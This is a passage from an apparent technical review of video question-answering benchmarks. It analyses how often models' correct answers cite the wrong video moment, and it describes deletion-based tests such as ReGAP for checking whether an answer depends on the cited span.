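Dividing the joint rate by accuracy gives the share of correct answers with a well-located moment. The same share for wrong answers can also be calculated using the overall hit rate. All figures are percentages for the first sequence.

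| Model | Correct answers | Hits at 0.3 | Both | Hits among correct answers | Hits among wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.78 | 23.14 | 15.12 | 24.9 | 20.4 |
| Gemini-2-Flash | 53.01 | 31.63 | 19.70 | 37.2 | 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.53 | 17.03 | 10.73 | 19.7 | 13.9 |
| Video-LLaMA3 | 41.94 | 35.73 | 15.41 | 36.7 | 35.0 |

GPT-4o located the moment for about a quarter of its correct answers, Gemini-2-Flash for more than a third and Qwen2.5-VL-7B for a fifth. These figures are generous, because the 0.3 threshold for temporal overlap is lenient. If a spatial overlap of at least 0.1 is also required, GPT-4o meets all the requirements on 4.5% of all questions, Gemini-2-Flash on 3.5% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 4.7%.

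The last two columns are surprisingly close. Whether Video-LLaMA3 recognized what happened made almost no difference to how well it could say when. This is partly because a model that gets "what" wrong receives the correct answer in the next prompt, so it searches for the same event as a model that got it right.

### What the "when" question can establish

A "when" question in *V-STaR* names an event, and the model must give its start and end times. This tests an ability needed for timed reasoning, but it doesn't grade the times in a model's own reasoning chain. There, the model must first identify which event matters. It may accurately time the wrong event, or support its answer with a different moment that is easier to find.

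Each set of questions also covers only one event. The passport question from earlier depends on three events, so it would need three "when" questions, and the model would still not have to work out how the events are related. And because the model answers "what" in a separate prompt, a wrong answer to "when" doesn't show which frames influenced its answer to "what".

The test specifies exactly what the model should look for, which makes the task easier, but most of the 16 models still often failed. Cheng and colleagues offer three explanations.

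The main evidence offered that models match still images and don't follow motion is the steep drop in scores from "what" to "when" and "where". That drop is hard to interpret because accuracy and overlap are on different scales, and Cheng and colleagues give no human score to show what a good overlap would be. They also write that overlaps stay below 20%, although their table has Gemini-2-Flash at 24.5% and Video-LLaMA3 at 23.0% for time. More importantly, many of the events are visible in a single frame, such as a boy holding a cellphone or an adult holding a bat. A model that matched still images well should be able to find these events, so failing to find them isn't a sign of poor motion perception.

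The boxes are better evidence that the models ignore motion. In one example, two people walk up a flight of stairs, and the reference box around the stairs moves from the middle of the picture to the right between 6 and 19 seconds. One model gave exactly the same box at both times. Testing the models on shuffled frames would be more direct, because a model that ignores motion should answer equally well whether or not the frames are in order.

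Cheng and colleagues argue that models know more than they can express, based on the gap between the two sequences and the improvement when the prompt supplies true answers. A simpler explanation for both results is that the task became easier. Their idea may well be right, but testing it requires changing how the model reports an event while keeping the event the same. The experiment described earlier did this, and models located events far better when they answered yes or no for each clip.

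**Models may guess from associations in language.** A model could associate a phrase like "on the grass" with a bat and answer without checking the video. High accuracy with poor grounding would fit this explanation, but it would also fit a model that saw the bat and is bad at stating times. Asking the same questions without the video, as Nagrani and colleagues did for *MINERVA*, would help separate the two explanations. Cheng and colleagues report no such test.

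The paper's tables contradict its claim that all models do much worse on tutorials, where associations are less help. Gemini-2-Flash had an LGM of 55.6 on tutorials in the first sequence, compared with 36.1 overall, and LLaVA-Video and Video-LLaMA3 also did better on tutorials. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-7B did worse, but tutorials average 25 minutes, so the length of the videos could be the reason.

### Later models

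The *V-STaR Leaderboard* (V-STaR Contributors) lists only the original 14 models. Later scores come from papers about new training methods, most of which reward a model for citing evidence as well as for answering. *Open-o3-Video* (2025) describes a model that writes timestamps and boxes into its reasoning. In *VISD* (2026), Lin, Lv and colleagues retested that model along with a similar one, VisionCoach, and their own. The newest results, from October 2026, are in *MeSD* by Zhu, Fang and colleagues, which reports the highest total so far. All five models in the table have about 7 billion parameters. The LGM here is the mean of both sequences.

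| Model | What | When, first | When, second | Where, first | Where, second | Mean LGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-o3-Video | 61.0 | 24.5 | 24.0 | 25.4 | 6.0 | 46.6 |
| VisionCoach | 61.2 | 25.4 | 25.4 | 27.1 | 5.3 | 47.5 |
| VISD | 61.9 | 26.8 | 27.2 | 26.7 | 6.3 | 48.9 |
| SER | 61.6 | 27.9 | 27.3 | 30.7 | 5.1 | 49.6 |
| MeSD | 63.7 | 25.8 | 25.0 | 28.1 | 6.5 | 50.2 |

All five beat the whole-video rule in both sequences, and their accuracy is similar to or slightly above GPT-4o's. Temporal localization has improved slowly. The best mean tIoU in the first sequence rose from 24.5% for Gemini-2-Flash in March 2025 to 27.9% for SER in June 2026, and MeSD did not improve on SER's score. The newest proprietary models in these papers' comparisons are GPT-4o and Gemini-2-Flash, so the table doesn't show how well current frontier models would do.

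The formula also explains why MeSD ranks first. SER locates the moment better in both sequences and has a slightly higher arithmetic mean (35.7% against 35.5%). But MeSD's 2.1-point lead in accuracy adds 1.9 to its LGM, which more than makes up for its weaker grounding.

The totals for SER and MeSD differ by 0.6, which is also less than the variation between tests of the same model. Lin and colleagues measured a mean LGM of 45.8 for Open-o3-Video, while *SER* and Zhu and colleagues both list 46.6, a difference of 0.8.

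A larger discrepancy affects the reported gains. The later papers give the baseline, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an accuracy of 33.5%, whereas Cheng and colleagues measured 54.5%. SER's accuracy is 28.1 points above the first figure and 7.1 above the second. Its gain in mean tIoU, which measures timing, is instead smaller against the later papers' baseline (15.4%) than against Cheng and colleagues' (11.5%). The number of frames may be one cause, since Zhu and colleagues used at most 16 per video in their experiments, while Cheng and colleagues allowed Qwen2.5-VL-7B up to 786.

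The main *V-STaR* tables for VISD, SER and MeSD leave out the joint rates, so they don't show how often these models also identify the right moment when they answer correctly.

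## How often correct answers cite the wrong moment

In an example from *SER*, two models correctly answer that an adult in a video leans on a chair, but one of them, Open-o3-Video, cites the wrong moment. Grading only the answers gives both models the same mark. Few papers report the share of correct answers that cite the wrong moment, but readers can often calculate it from other figures in the papers.

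### The miss rate and its arithmetic

The miss rate is the share of correct answers whose cited span misses the reference span.

Miss rate = 1 − grounded accuracy / accuracy

If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and 15 of those answers come with a hit, its grounded accuracy is 15% and its miss rate is 1 − 15/60, or 75%. A model that answers only 20 correctly, 15 of them with a hit, has the same grounded accuracy but a miss rate of 25%, so the miss rate can't be calculated from grounded accuracy alone.

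Accuracy and the overall hit rate don't determine the miss rate either, because hits can accompany correct or wrong answers. The table shows three possibilities for a model with 60 correct answers and 40 hits in 100 questions.

| Where the hits fall | Correct, hit | Correct, miss | Wrong, hit | Wrong, miss | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on correct answers | 40 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 33% |
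| Evenly on both | 24 | 36 | 16 | 24 | 60% |
| All on wrong answers | 0 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100% |

Mean tIoU is even less informative because it doesn't determine the hit rate. If 100 spans each score 0.25, the mean is 0.25 and there are no hits at a threshold of 0.5. If 50 spans score 0.5 and the other 50 score 0, the mean is the same but the hit rate is 50%.

Calculating the miss rate therefore requires a joint count, which scores the answer and the cited moment together for each question. The joint rates for V-STaR, for example, imply miss rates of 75% for GPT-4o and 63% for Gemini-2-Flash at a threshold of 0.3.

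### What each benchmark counts as a miss

Most of the other evidence comes from benchmarks already discussed under scoring, but two have not come up yet. For *VideoZeroBench*, Meng, Tan and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 difficult questions about 138 videos and tested some of the newest models. For *EgoCoT-Bench*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade the reasoning behind answers to 3,172 questions about first-person videos.

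| Benchmark | What gets a score | What counts as a hit |
|---|---|---|
| NExT-GQA | One span per answer | At least half of the cited span lies in the reference |
| CG-Bench | The cited time for the whole answer | Any overlap |
| VideoZeroBench, by Meng and colleagues | A pooled set of spans per answer | tIoU above 0.3 |
| *CaST-Bench* | A set of evidence items per answer | Combined overlap in time and place of at least 0.1 |
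| *EG-VQA* | A set of timed descriptions per answer | Time and description both match |
| Video-HolmesV2, by Wei and colleagues | A set of spans and descriptions per answer | No cutoff (graded score) |
| EgoCoT-Bench, by Dai and colleagues | The text of the whole reasoning | Judge's score above 2 out of 5 |
| V-STORM, by Jiao and colleagues | All times and places cited in the reasoning | No cutoff (graded score) |

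None of the eight gives a separate score for each step. Several let a model cite many pieces of evidence, but they combine these into one result per answer, which can hide a missed step. Suppose an answer depends on three ten-second events, and the model cites one of them perfectly but misses the other two. The pooled tIoU is 10/30, or 0.33, which VideoZeroBench still counts as a hit.

### NExT-GQA and CG-Bench

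NExT-GQA dates from 2023, but *EG-VQA* includes results on it for several models with about 7 billion parameters, all released in 2025. The table's figures are percentages, and the last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Model | Mean tIoU | Correct answers | Correct with a hit | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoChat-R1 | 30.8 | 75.6 | 20.7 | 73 |
| Time-R1 | 28.6 | 78.4 | 19.4 | 75 |
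| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16.6 | 72.7 | 11.1 | 85 |
| TW-GRPO | 17.4 | 74.0 | 10.5 | 86 |
| VideoChat-R1.5 | 15.4 | 77.9 | 9.1 | 88 |

TW-GRPO beats Qwen2.5-VL-7B on both accuracy and mean tIoU but has a slightly higher miss rate, so comparing only those two averages would put the models in the wrong order for miss rate. Of the five models, VideoChat-R1.5 has almost the highest accuracy and the worst miss rate.

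These rates are high even compared with citing moments at random. The reference fills about a fifth of the average NExT-GQA video, so a model that cited a random instant would get a hit about 20% of the time. Three of the five models got hits on only 12% to 15% of their correct answers. They probably located some of the events but cited spans so long that more than half of each lay outside the reference.

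Newer training methods have helped. *TimeThink* lists grounded accuracies on NExT-GQA of 12.8% to 18.1% for several older systems, 28.2% for VideoMind and 29.1% for its own model. The list omits plain accuracy. If the best model answers 73% to 78% of the questions correctly, like the models in the table, its miss rate is still about 60% to 63%.

CG-Bench videos are much longer, averaging 27 minutes, and any overlap with the reference span counts as a hit. Even so, *TimeThink* reports grounded accuracies of only 4.4% for GPT-4o, 4.0% for its own model and 2.5% for Gemini-1.5-Pro. Overall accuracy is again missing, but if GPT-4o answered at least 9% of the questions correctly, more than half of its correct answers cited a span that didn't overlap the reference.

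Meng and colleagues put the best accuracy on CG-Bench at 65.5% as of August 2026. The 4.4% figure comes from a different model, so dividing it by 65.5% would be a mistake.

### Newer models on VideoZeroBench

VideoZeroBench gives the most direct evidence about recent models. Its videos average 11 minutes, and its questions depend on details such as small objects and brief events. Annotators with doctoral-level training wrote the questions and marked the evidence. Colleagues who hadn't worked on a question then checked it by watching the whole video. Models must answer with a number, a single word or a fixed phrase instead of picking from a list of options.

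Meng and colleagues asked for the answer in one prompt and for the supporting times in another. The table shows percentages.

| Model | Input | Correct answers | Correct with a hit | Miss rate | Adjusted miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | Whole video | 24.8 | 14.2 | 43 | 35 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | Up to 96 frames | 18.8 | 6.4 | 66 | 61 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | Whole video | 17.0 | 8.0 | 53 | 47 |
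| Gemini-2.5-Pro | Whole video | 16.4 | 7.2 | 56 | 50 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | Up to 160 frames | 10.6 | 3.8 | 64 | 59 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Up to 250 frames | 10.6 | 0.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Up to 384 frames | 9.6 | 3.4 | 65 | 60 |
| GPT-5.2 | Up to 96 frames | 8.0 | 1.8 | 78 | 75 |

Annotators marked no time for 58 of the 500 questions, so an answer to one of these can never count as a hit. The adjusted rate in the last column leaves these questions out, on the assumption that each model answers them correctly as often as the other questions.

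Of the models, Gemini-3.7-Flash has the lowest miss rate and the highest accuracy. People did far better on both measures. On a sample of 50 questions, they answered 67.6% correctly, and they both answered correctly and located the evidence on 63.5%, so their miss rate was 6%.

The gap between Gemini-3.7-Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol is too large to be due to chance, even though the rates are based on only 124 and 94 correct answers. But it doesn't show that GPT-5.6-Sol is worse at locating what it sees. In an 11-minute video, 96 frames are about seven seconds apart. If a cue is visible for two seconds and the model cites a seven-second span containing it, the tIoU is 0.29, which counts as a miss.

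Asking for the times in a separate prompt might also produce wrong times that a single response would avoid, because the model has to search again without access to its answer. Meng and colleagues tested this with three models on a subset of questions. Grounded accuracy stayed low when the models gave the answer and the times together. For Gemini-3-Pro, it also stayed low with more lenient thresholds.

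Rewatching selected segments didn't solve the problem either. VideoChat-R1.5 picks out segments and looks at them more closely over three rounds. Its accuracy was 8.6% with three rounds, 1.8 percentage points higher than with one, but none of its correct answers came with a hit in either setting.

### Questions that need several pieces of evidence

*CaST-Bench*, published at CVPR 2026, comes closer to testing a chain. Its 2,066 questions are about causes and effects, such as why a woman stopped walking. Each question has an average of 2.36 pieces of evidence, and the model must list its own evidence, with times and bounding boxes, before answering. *CaST-Bench* counts a correct answer as spurious if none of the cited items overlaps the reference evidence by at least 0.1 in time and place. Dividing the spurious rate by the accuracy gives the miss rate, which is the share of correct answers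 that are spurious.

| Model | Correct answers (%) | Correct but spurious (%) | Miss rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.3 | 32.9 | 71 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 45.6 | 33.4 | 73 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 50.3 | 42.3 | 84 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 45.3 | 42.3 | 93 |
| InternVL-3.5-30B | 44.5 | 44.0 | 99 |

An overlap of 0.1 is stricter than it sounds because a model must match both the time and the box. An item with a tIoU of 0.3 and an average box overlap of 0.3 scores only 0.09. Some of these answers therefore cite the right moment but put the box in the wrong place. The models also had trouble with time, as the mean tIoU for their evidence was 0.22 for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 0.27 for GPT-5.

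The most accurate model in the table doesn't have the lowest miss rate. Gemini-2.5-Pro answered more questions correctly than Gemini-2.5-Flash but located the evidence less well. Larger models in a family often have higher spurious rates. *CaST-Bench* suggests that they may be better at picking a likely answer, or that they may notice the right evidence but fail to express it as times and boxes.

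*EG-VQA* requires a short description with each cited time instead of boxes. Its answers are open-ended, and each question has 2.27 pieces of evidence on average. It reports a time score, which ignores the descriptions, and EG-F1, which requires both the time and the description to match. Both scores are averages over several thresholds.

| | Fully correct answers (%) | Time score (%) | EG-F1 (%) | Joint score (%) |
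|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (200 questions) | 56.7 | 73.8 | 56.3 | 33.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 32.1 | 32.8 | 10.6 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4o | 28.8 | 15.6 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 24.8 | 17.0 | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 24.1 | 20.7 | 5.9 | 2.6 |

The joint score measures whether correct answers and matching evidence occur on the same questions, but it isn't a simple count, so it doesn't show exactly how often correct answers cite the wrong moment. The human results are the best guide to how strict the score is. People's joint score is well below their accuracy, so even careful viewers often cite evidence that differs from the reference. GPT-5.6 Luna still falls much further, from 32.1% accuracy to a joint score of 6.8%.

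Requiring a matching description cuts humans' evidence score by about a quarter and GPT-5.6 Luna's by two thirds. The model often seems to describe the wrong thing even when it cites the right time, so scoring the time alone would overstate how much it understood.

#### Video-HolmesV2

Wei and colleagues compared the reasoning accuracy and evidence scores of three models on films and series. Gemini-2.5-Pro had an accuracy of 73.1% and an evidence score of 35.2 on a scale of 0 to 100. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 65.2% and 28.6, and Qwen3-VL-235B scored 55.1% and 8.5. The comparison excludes smaller models because their evidence scores were close to zero.

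The ranking is the same on both measures, but the gap is much wider for evidence. Gemini-2.5-Pro is 1.3 times as accurate as Qwen3-VL-235B and has four times its evidence score. We can't calculate a miss rate from these figures, because the evidence score is a graded average of time and meaning. A score of 35.2 could mean about a third of the responses had perfect evidence and the rest had none, or that every response had middling evidence.

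Qwen3-VL-235B may have scored low partly because it processes pictures and text but not sound. The questions in Video-HolmesV2 depend on evidence from both the picture and the soundtrack.

### When the judge reads the reasoning

Results on EgoCoT-Bench are much more favorable. Dai and colleagues had Qwen-Max score each model's reasoning against a reference from 0 to 5. They call a correct answer spurious if its reasoning scores 2 or less. Their spurious correct rate is already a share of correct answers, so it needs no conversion.

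| Model | Correct answers (%) | Spurious among correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 70.7 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.9 | 4.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 64.1 | 5.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 60.8 | 24.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 44.3 | 22.9 |

GPT-5.2 has a spurious rate of 4% on EgoCoT-Bench and a miss rate of about 75% on VideoZeroBench. These rates are compatible because they measure different things. The EgoCoT-Bench judge checks whether the reasoning is coherent and agrees with the facts in the reference, and reasoning can pass that check without giving an accurate time. The two benchmarks also use different videos and questions.

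The spurious rate also depends on the cutoff. GPT-5.2's reasoning scores 2.85 on average across all answers. If its wrong answers average between 1 and 2, its correct ones average only about 3.3 to 3.7. Many of those are probably just above the cutoff, so a stricter one could raise the spurious rate considerably. The judge agreed well with people, giving the same score on 75.3% of 2,800 responses and coming within one point on 96.7%, but a one-point difference can decide whether an answer near the cutoff counts as spurious.

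### Good evidence and wrong answers

Results on V-STORM suggest the opposite. Jiao and colleagues instructed models to cite times and object locations at each reasoning step, then compared questions about the timing or order of events with compositional questions, which require combining several observations. The grounding scores appear to be out of 5.

| Model | Accuracy, temporal (%) | Accuracy, compositional (%) | Grounding, temporal | Grounding, compositional |
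|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79.1 | 41.7 | 3.58 | 3.75 |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 80.9 | 40.4 | 3.97 | 3.96 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 75.5 | 34.8 | 3.61 | 4.06 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 80.7 | 32.3 | 3.92 | 4.06 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 58.5 | 16.0 | 1.48 | 1.38 |

Accuracy fell by half or more for most of these models, while grounding stayed about the same or improved. Jiao and colleagues conclude that the models can often find the evidence but can't combine it into a correct argument.

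This is compatible with a high miss rate, because one model can produce many correct answers with poor evidence, which the miss rate describes, and many wrong answers with good evidence, which V-STORM draws attention to. On VideoZeroBench, Gemini-3.7-Flash had a mean tIoU of 0.43 across the 442 questions with a reference time. To reach that average, it must have had hits on at least 82 questions, and it answered only 71 of those correctly. The true number of hits is probably much higher, since 82 would be enough only if every hit matched the reference perfectly.

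The claim that models find the evidence on V-STORM is less well supported than the drop in accuracy. A language model assigns the grounding score, and accurate locations could make up for inaccurate times. Some questions also state timestamps and coordinates, which a model could copy into its reasoning without finding anything. The scores are averages over all answers, so they don't show whether the wrong answers had good evidence.

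The drop may not come from an inability to combine observations either. Jiao and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 95,000 of their samples without any written reasoning, and its accuracy on complex questions rose from 22.1% to 70.8%. Adding reasoning with times and places raised it only to 73.2%. Training on the answers alone may have taught the model to combine evidence, but it may also have taught it what this type of question requires and which wrong options to avoid.

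VideoLLaMA3-7B answers 16.0% of compositional questions correctly, which is lower than random guessing would give with six or fewer options. The wrong options describe things that are in the video, so a model that recognizes part of the evidence may choose one of them.

*CaST-Bench* tests more directly whether finding or combining evidence is harder. When models received the reference chain, without any statements that gave away the answer, accuracy rose from 50.3% to 75.6% for Gemini-2.5-Pro and from 46.3% to 71.9% for GPT-5. People scored 91.9% without this help. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, poor evidence therefore accounts for about 25 points of the gap to human accuracy, and about 16 points remain with the correct evidence. On these questions, finding and describing the evidence seems to be a larger problem than combining it.

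### Why a correct answer can miss

A miss can mean that the model guessed, the reference is incomplete, the video shows the evidence twice, or the model saw the right moment but stated the wrong time. The answer lacks support in the video only if the model guessed.

#### Guessing

Wei and colleagues argue that Qwen3-VL-235B guesses answers from knowledge gained in training and then invents the evidence. However, they chose films and series released after 2024, which models were unlikely to have seen in training, and discarded questions that models could answer confidently from silent frames or subtitles alone. These precautions should have removed many easy guesses. The paper reports no test in which Qwen3-VL-235B answers without the video.

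Two other studies include such a test, which gives a rough limit on how many correct answers could be guesses. On VideoZeroBench, Gemini-3-Pro answered 6.8% of the questions correctly with neither picture nor sound, and 17.0% with the video. It gave a correct answer with a miss on 9.0% of all questions, and about 2 points of that probably come from questions with no reference time. Guessing could therefore explain most of these misses, if the lucky answers are also the ones with wrong citations.

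On *CaST-Bench*, Gemini-2.5-Pro answered 23.1% of questions correctly from the text alone, compared with 16.7% for random choice. It gave spurious answers to 42.3% of all questions, so guessing from the text could explain at most about half of those answers. That limit is too low if seeing the general scene also helps the model rule out options.

#### Incomplete references and repeated evidence

The check wrongly counts a miss if the model cites good evidence that the annotator overlooked, or a repeat that the annotator left unmarked.

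Human results suggest that VideoZeroBench's references rarely leave out good evidence. People who had not seen the references had a miss rate of 6%, which would be higher if good evidence were often left out. But the sample is small, and models might use evidence that people ignore. Differences from the reference are a much more serious concern on *EG-VQA*, where people's own EG-F1 is only 56.3%.

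Annotators miss fewer segments when they are asked to be thorough. *Evidence-Backed Video Question Answering* (2026) gave annotators each question with its correct answer and asked them to mark every segment essential to that answer. But this instruction leaves unclear how to mark repeated evidence. If a goal and its replay both show who scored, neither is essential, because a viewer could answer from the other.

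*CaST-Bench* addresses both problems by discarding any question that Gemini-2.5-Pro still answered correctly after the marked evidence regions were masked. This removes many questions that have evidence elsewhere in the video.

#### Seeing the moment but misstating the time

The same filter makes it more plausible that models use evidence they can't cite. *CaST-Bench* kept only questions that Gemini-2.5-Pro failed with the evidence masked. With the full video, the model answered half of them correctly, so it probably used that evidence for many of those answers. Yet 84% of its correct answers cited nothing that matched the evidence. Luck weakens this argument, because a model that guesses wrong with the evidence masked may guess right with the full video.

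*Your VLM Already Knows When* provides stronger support, because its yes-or-no questions about each clip located far more events than written times did. Qwen3.5-397B's results on VideoZeroBench may be another case. The model answered slightly more questions correctly than Qwen3-VL-235B, an older model from the same developer, but its mean tIoU was 0.03, compared with 0.20. It seems unlikely that the newer model detects so much less in the videos, so a problem with how it writes times would better explain the difference.

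#### How to separate the explanations

An experiment could run three checks on each correct answer in which a model's citation misses the reference span. First, a person watches only the cited span and judges whether it supports the answer. Second, the model answers again with the reference span removed from the video. Third, the model labels each clip of the video by whether it shows the evidence.

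| Explanation | Cited span supports the answer | Answer stays correct without the reference span | Model picks out the reference clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | No | Yes, if the guess is stable | Not necessarily |
| Incomplete reference | Yes | Often | Not necessarily |
| Evidence shown twice | Yes | Yes | Yes, along with the other clip |
| Misstated time | No | Usually not | Yes |

No single check is enough. If the model still answers correctly after the experimenter removes the reference span, it may have guessed or used a second showing of the event, and only someone who watches the cited span can tell which. The experimenter should also repeat each question several times, since a model that guesses right in one run may guess wrong in the next.

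Selecting questions carefully can simplify the experiment. For their EviCe dataset, Shu and colleagues keep a question only if two judge models answer it correctly from the full video and from the marked evidence alone, but both fail when that evidence is removed. Since neither judge could answer from the rest of the video, a correct answer that cites the wrong moment is most likely a guess or a misstated time. The yes-or-no question about each clip can help distinguish the two.

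## Testing whether the answer depends on the cited moment

A model can answer correctly and cite the right span without having used that span. In the kitchen video, for example, it might cite the boy's action but get its answer, "the drawer", from the later shot of the open drawer. Grounded accuracy can't detect this, so the experimenter has to change the video and see whether the answer changes.

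Shu and colleagues first took questions that models had answered correctly, deleted the span each model had cited, and asked again. Accuracy was about the same as after deleting random spans of equal length, and far above what the models could guess from the text. But if a model cites the wrong moment, deleting that moment won't lower its accuracy, even if the model depends heavily on the right one. To tell whether a model relies little on the evidence or cites the wrong moment, the experimenter needs videos in which the evidence appears in only one place, and that place is known.

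### Annotated spans that the answer does not need

Benchmarks with reference spans seem to offer such videos. To test this, Shu and colleagues deleted the annotated span from the videos in four of them (NExT-GQA, CG-Bench, ReXTime and DeVE-QA). Qwen2.5-VL-7B still answered about 90% of the questions it had got right with the full video. On NExT-GQA the figure was 90.8%, compared with 97.3% after deleting a random segment of the same length. On CG-Bench the figures were 89.4% and 95.4%. Two other models gave similar results, including one with no components from the Qwen family.

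A model that answers correctly without seeing the annotated span must have either used evidence elsewhere in the video or guessed. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered around 40% of the questions from the text alone, and Shu and colleagues attribute most of the remaining 50 points to evidence elsewhere in the video.

That split is rough, because the 40% is a share of all questions and the 90% is a share of those the model had answered correctly. With the full video, the model got 76% of the NExT-GQA questions right. If these include every question it can guess from the text, guessing could explain up to 40/76, or 53%, of its correct answers. Either way, a hit on these benchmarks doesn't show that the model needed the span. Some of the answers counted as having wrong citations on NExT-GQA and CG-Bench probably also have real support in the video.

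### ReGAP, step by step

The Reliance Gap, or ReGAP, measures how much confidence a model loses in its answer when the span it cited is removed. The metric does not need a reference span. The procedure for multiple-choice questions is as follows:

1. Run the model on the full video. Record its answer, its cited span and the probability it gives that answer.
2. Delete the frames in the cited span, with a margin of one second on each side. Run the model again and record the probability of the original answer.
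3. Delete a random block of the same length from the rest of the video instead. Do this three times, with a different block each time, and average the probabilities.
4. Convert the results of steps 2 and 3 to log-odds and subtract.
5. Average the differences over all questions, then divide by the model's typical confidence.

log-odds(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

c = log-odds(average p after random deletions) − log-odds(p after deleting the cited span)

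ReGAP = mean of c / mean of |log-odds(p on the full video)|

Log-odds stretch the scale near certainty, so a fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.90 is a loss of 2.4, and a fall from 0.60 to 0.51 is a loss of 0.4. The random deletions show how much confidence the model loses when any frames are removed. The final division allows comparisons between models that differ in confidence.

In a hypothetical example, a model gives its answer a probability of 0.90 on the full video, 0.88 on average after random deletions, and 0.60 after its cited span is deleted.

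c = ln(0.88 / 0.12) − ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 1.992 − 0.405 = 1.587

ReGAP = 1.587 / ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 1.587 / 2.197 = 0.72

A value of 0 means the cited span matters no more than random frames. At 1, deleting the span typically lowers the probability of the answer to about one half. The value is negative when random deletions lower the probability more than deleting the span does. This happens if the model takes its answer from frames outside the cited span, which only the random blocks can remove.

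### ReliaNeedle

To test the measure, Shu and colleagues built ReliaNeedle, a set of 725 videos with one question each. For each video, they inserted a short clip of an everyday action (the needle) at a random point in unrelated footage and wrote a question that only the clip can answer. One question asks what a person did with a sandwich, and the options are "took", "ate", "put down" and "threw". The finished videos last 101 seconds on average and the needles 15 seconds.

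Two annotators reviewed 1,000 candidate questions and removed 275. Most of these were badly posed, but 32 could be answered without the needle and 46 had a needle that shared content with the surrounding video. On the questions in the final set that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered correctly, deleting the needle cut its accuracy to below 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

Because the experimenters knew where the evidence was, they could replace the model's cited span with other spans and check how ReGAP changed. ReGAP was above 1 when the span matched the needle, fell as they moved the span away, and became negative once the span covered only unrelated footage. Making the span narrower or wider also lowered ReGAP. A narrower span leaves part of the needle for the model to use. A wider one removes no further evidence, but the random blocks grow with it and do more damage, so the difference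 shrinks. A model therefore can't raise its score by citing most of the video.

### Ten models and their backbones

Shu and colleagues then tested ten models trained to cite moments, and compared each with its backbone, the general-purpose model it was built from. The first nine in the table started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the last from Qwen3-VL-4B. The flip gap, a simpler measure, is the share of answers that change after deleting the cited span minus the share that change after deleting a random one.

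| Model | Correct answers (%) | Hits at 0.3 (%) | ReGAP | ReGAP on hits | ReGAP on misses | Flip gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (backbone) | 57.2 | 46.0 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 24.4 |
| Video-o3 | 67.3 | 64.7 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 30.1 |
| LOVE-R1 | 58.5 | 67.1 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.22 | 25.2 |
| VisionCoach | 65.8 | 62.3 | 0.47 | 0.76 | −0.02 | 22.3 |
| VideoChat-R1.5 | 61.7 | 47.1 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.06 | 24.3 |
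| VideoChat-R1 | 52.6 | 46.8 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.08 | 20.1 |
| Open-o3-Video | 66.8 | 42.9 | 0.27 | 0.76 | −0.10 | 12.4 |
| Conan | 60.0 | 19.6 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 11.0 |
| VideoZoomer | 64.3 | 7.7 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 10.1 |
| Video-Thinker | 54.1 | 17.5 | −0.01 | 0.38 | −0.10 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B (backbone) | 57.4 | 55.5 | 0.71 | 1.03 | 0.32 | 45.3 |
| Open-o3-Video-v2 | 65.5 | 77.4 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 30.4 |

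Nine of the ten models have a lower ReGAP than their backbone, and Video-o3's is practically equal to its backbone's. Most answer more questions correctly than their backbone, and several locate the needle more often. All ten also score lower than their backbone when only hits count, so poor localization doesn't fully explain the lower scores.

But the comparison with the backbone depends heavily on the division by confidence, because the specialized models are much more confident in their answers. Video-o3 gives 90% of its full-video answers a probability of at least 0.9999, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B does so for 1.4%. Before the division, Video-o3's average loss in log-odds is 5.40 and the backbone's is 1.15. The flip gap avoids this problem because it ignores confidence, and the specialized models compare less badly on it. Five are clearly below their backbone, Video-o3 is clearly above it, and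 the other four are too close to separate.

VideoZoomer may also score low because the spans it requests average 1.7 seconds, so deleting them leaves most of a 15-second needle in place. Judging by the table, training models to cite moments has often lowered their reliance on those moments and has rarely raised it.

Shu and colleagues also checked ReGAP against two measurements that don't involve deletion. In one, a separate model answered each question from the cited span alone. In the other, people rated how well the spans matched the part of the video that shows what the answer describes. Both produced nearly the same ranking of models as ReGAP, so the ranking is unlikely to be a side effect of deletion. However, both checks measure how informative a span is, and a model can cite an informative span it didn't use.

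### Replacing the cited span

ReGAP measures whether an answer depends on the frames inside the cited span. It doesn't test whether citing the span affected the answer, since a model could use those frames without relying on the citation. To test that, Shu and colleagues changed the citation and kept the video the same. They selected ReliaNeedle questions on which all the models in a comparison had cited the wrong moment, replaced the cited times with the correct ones partway through the response, and let each model continue.

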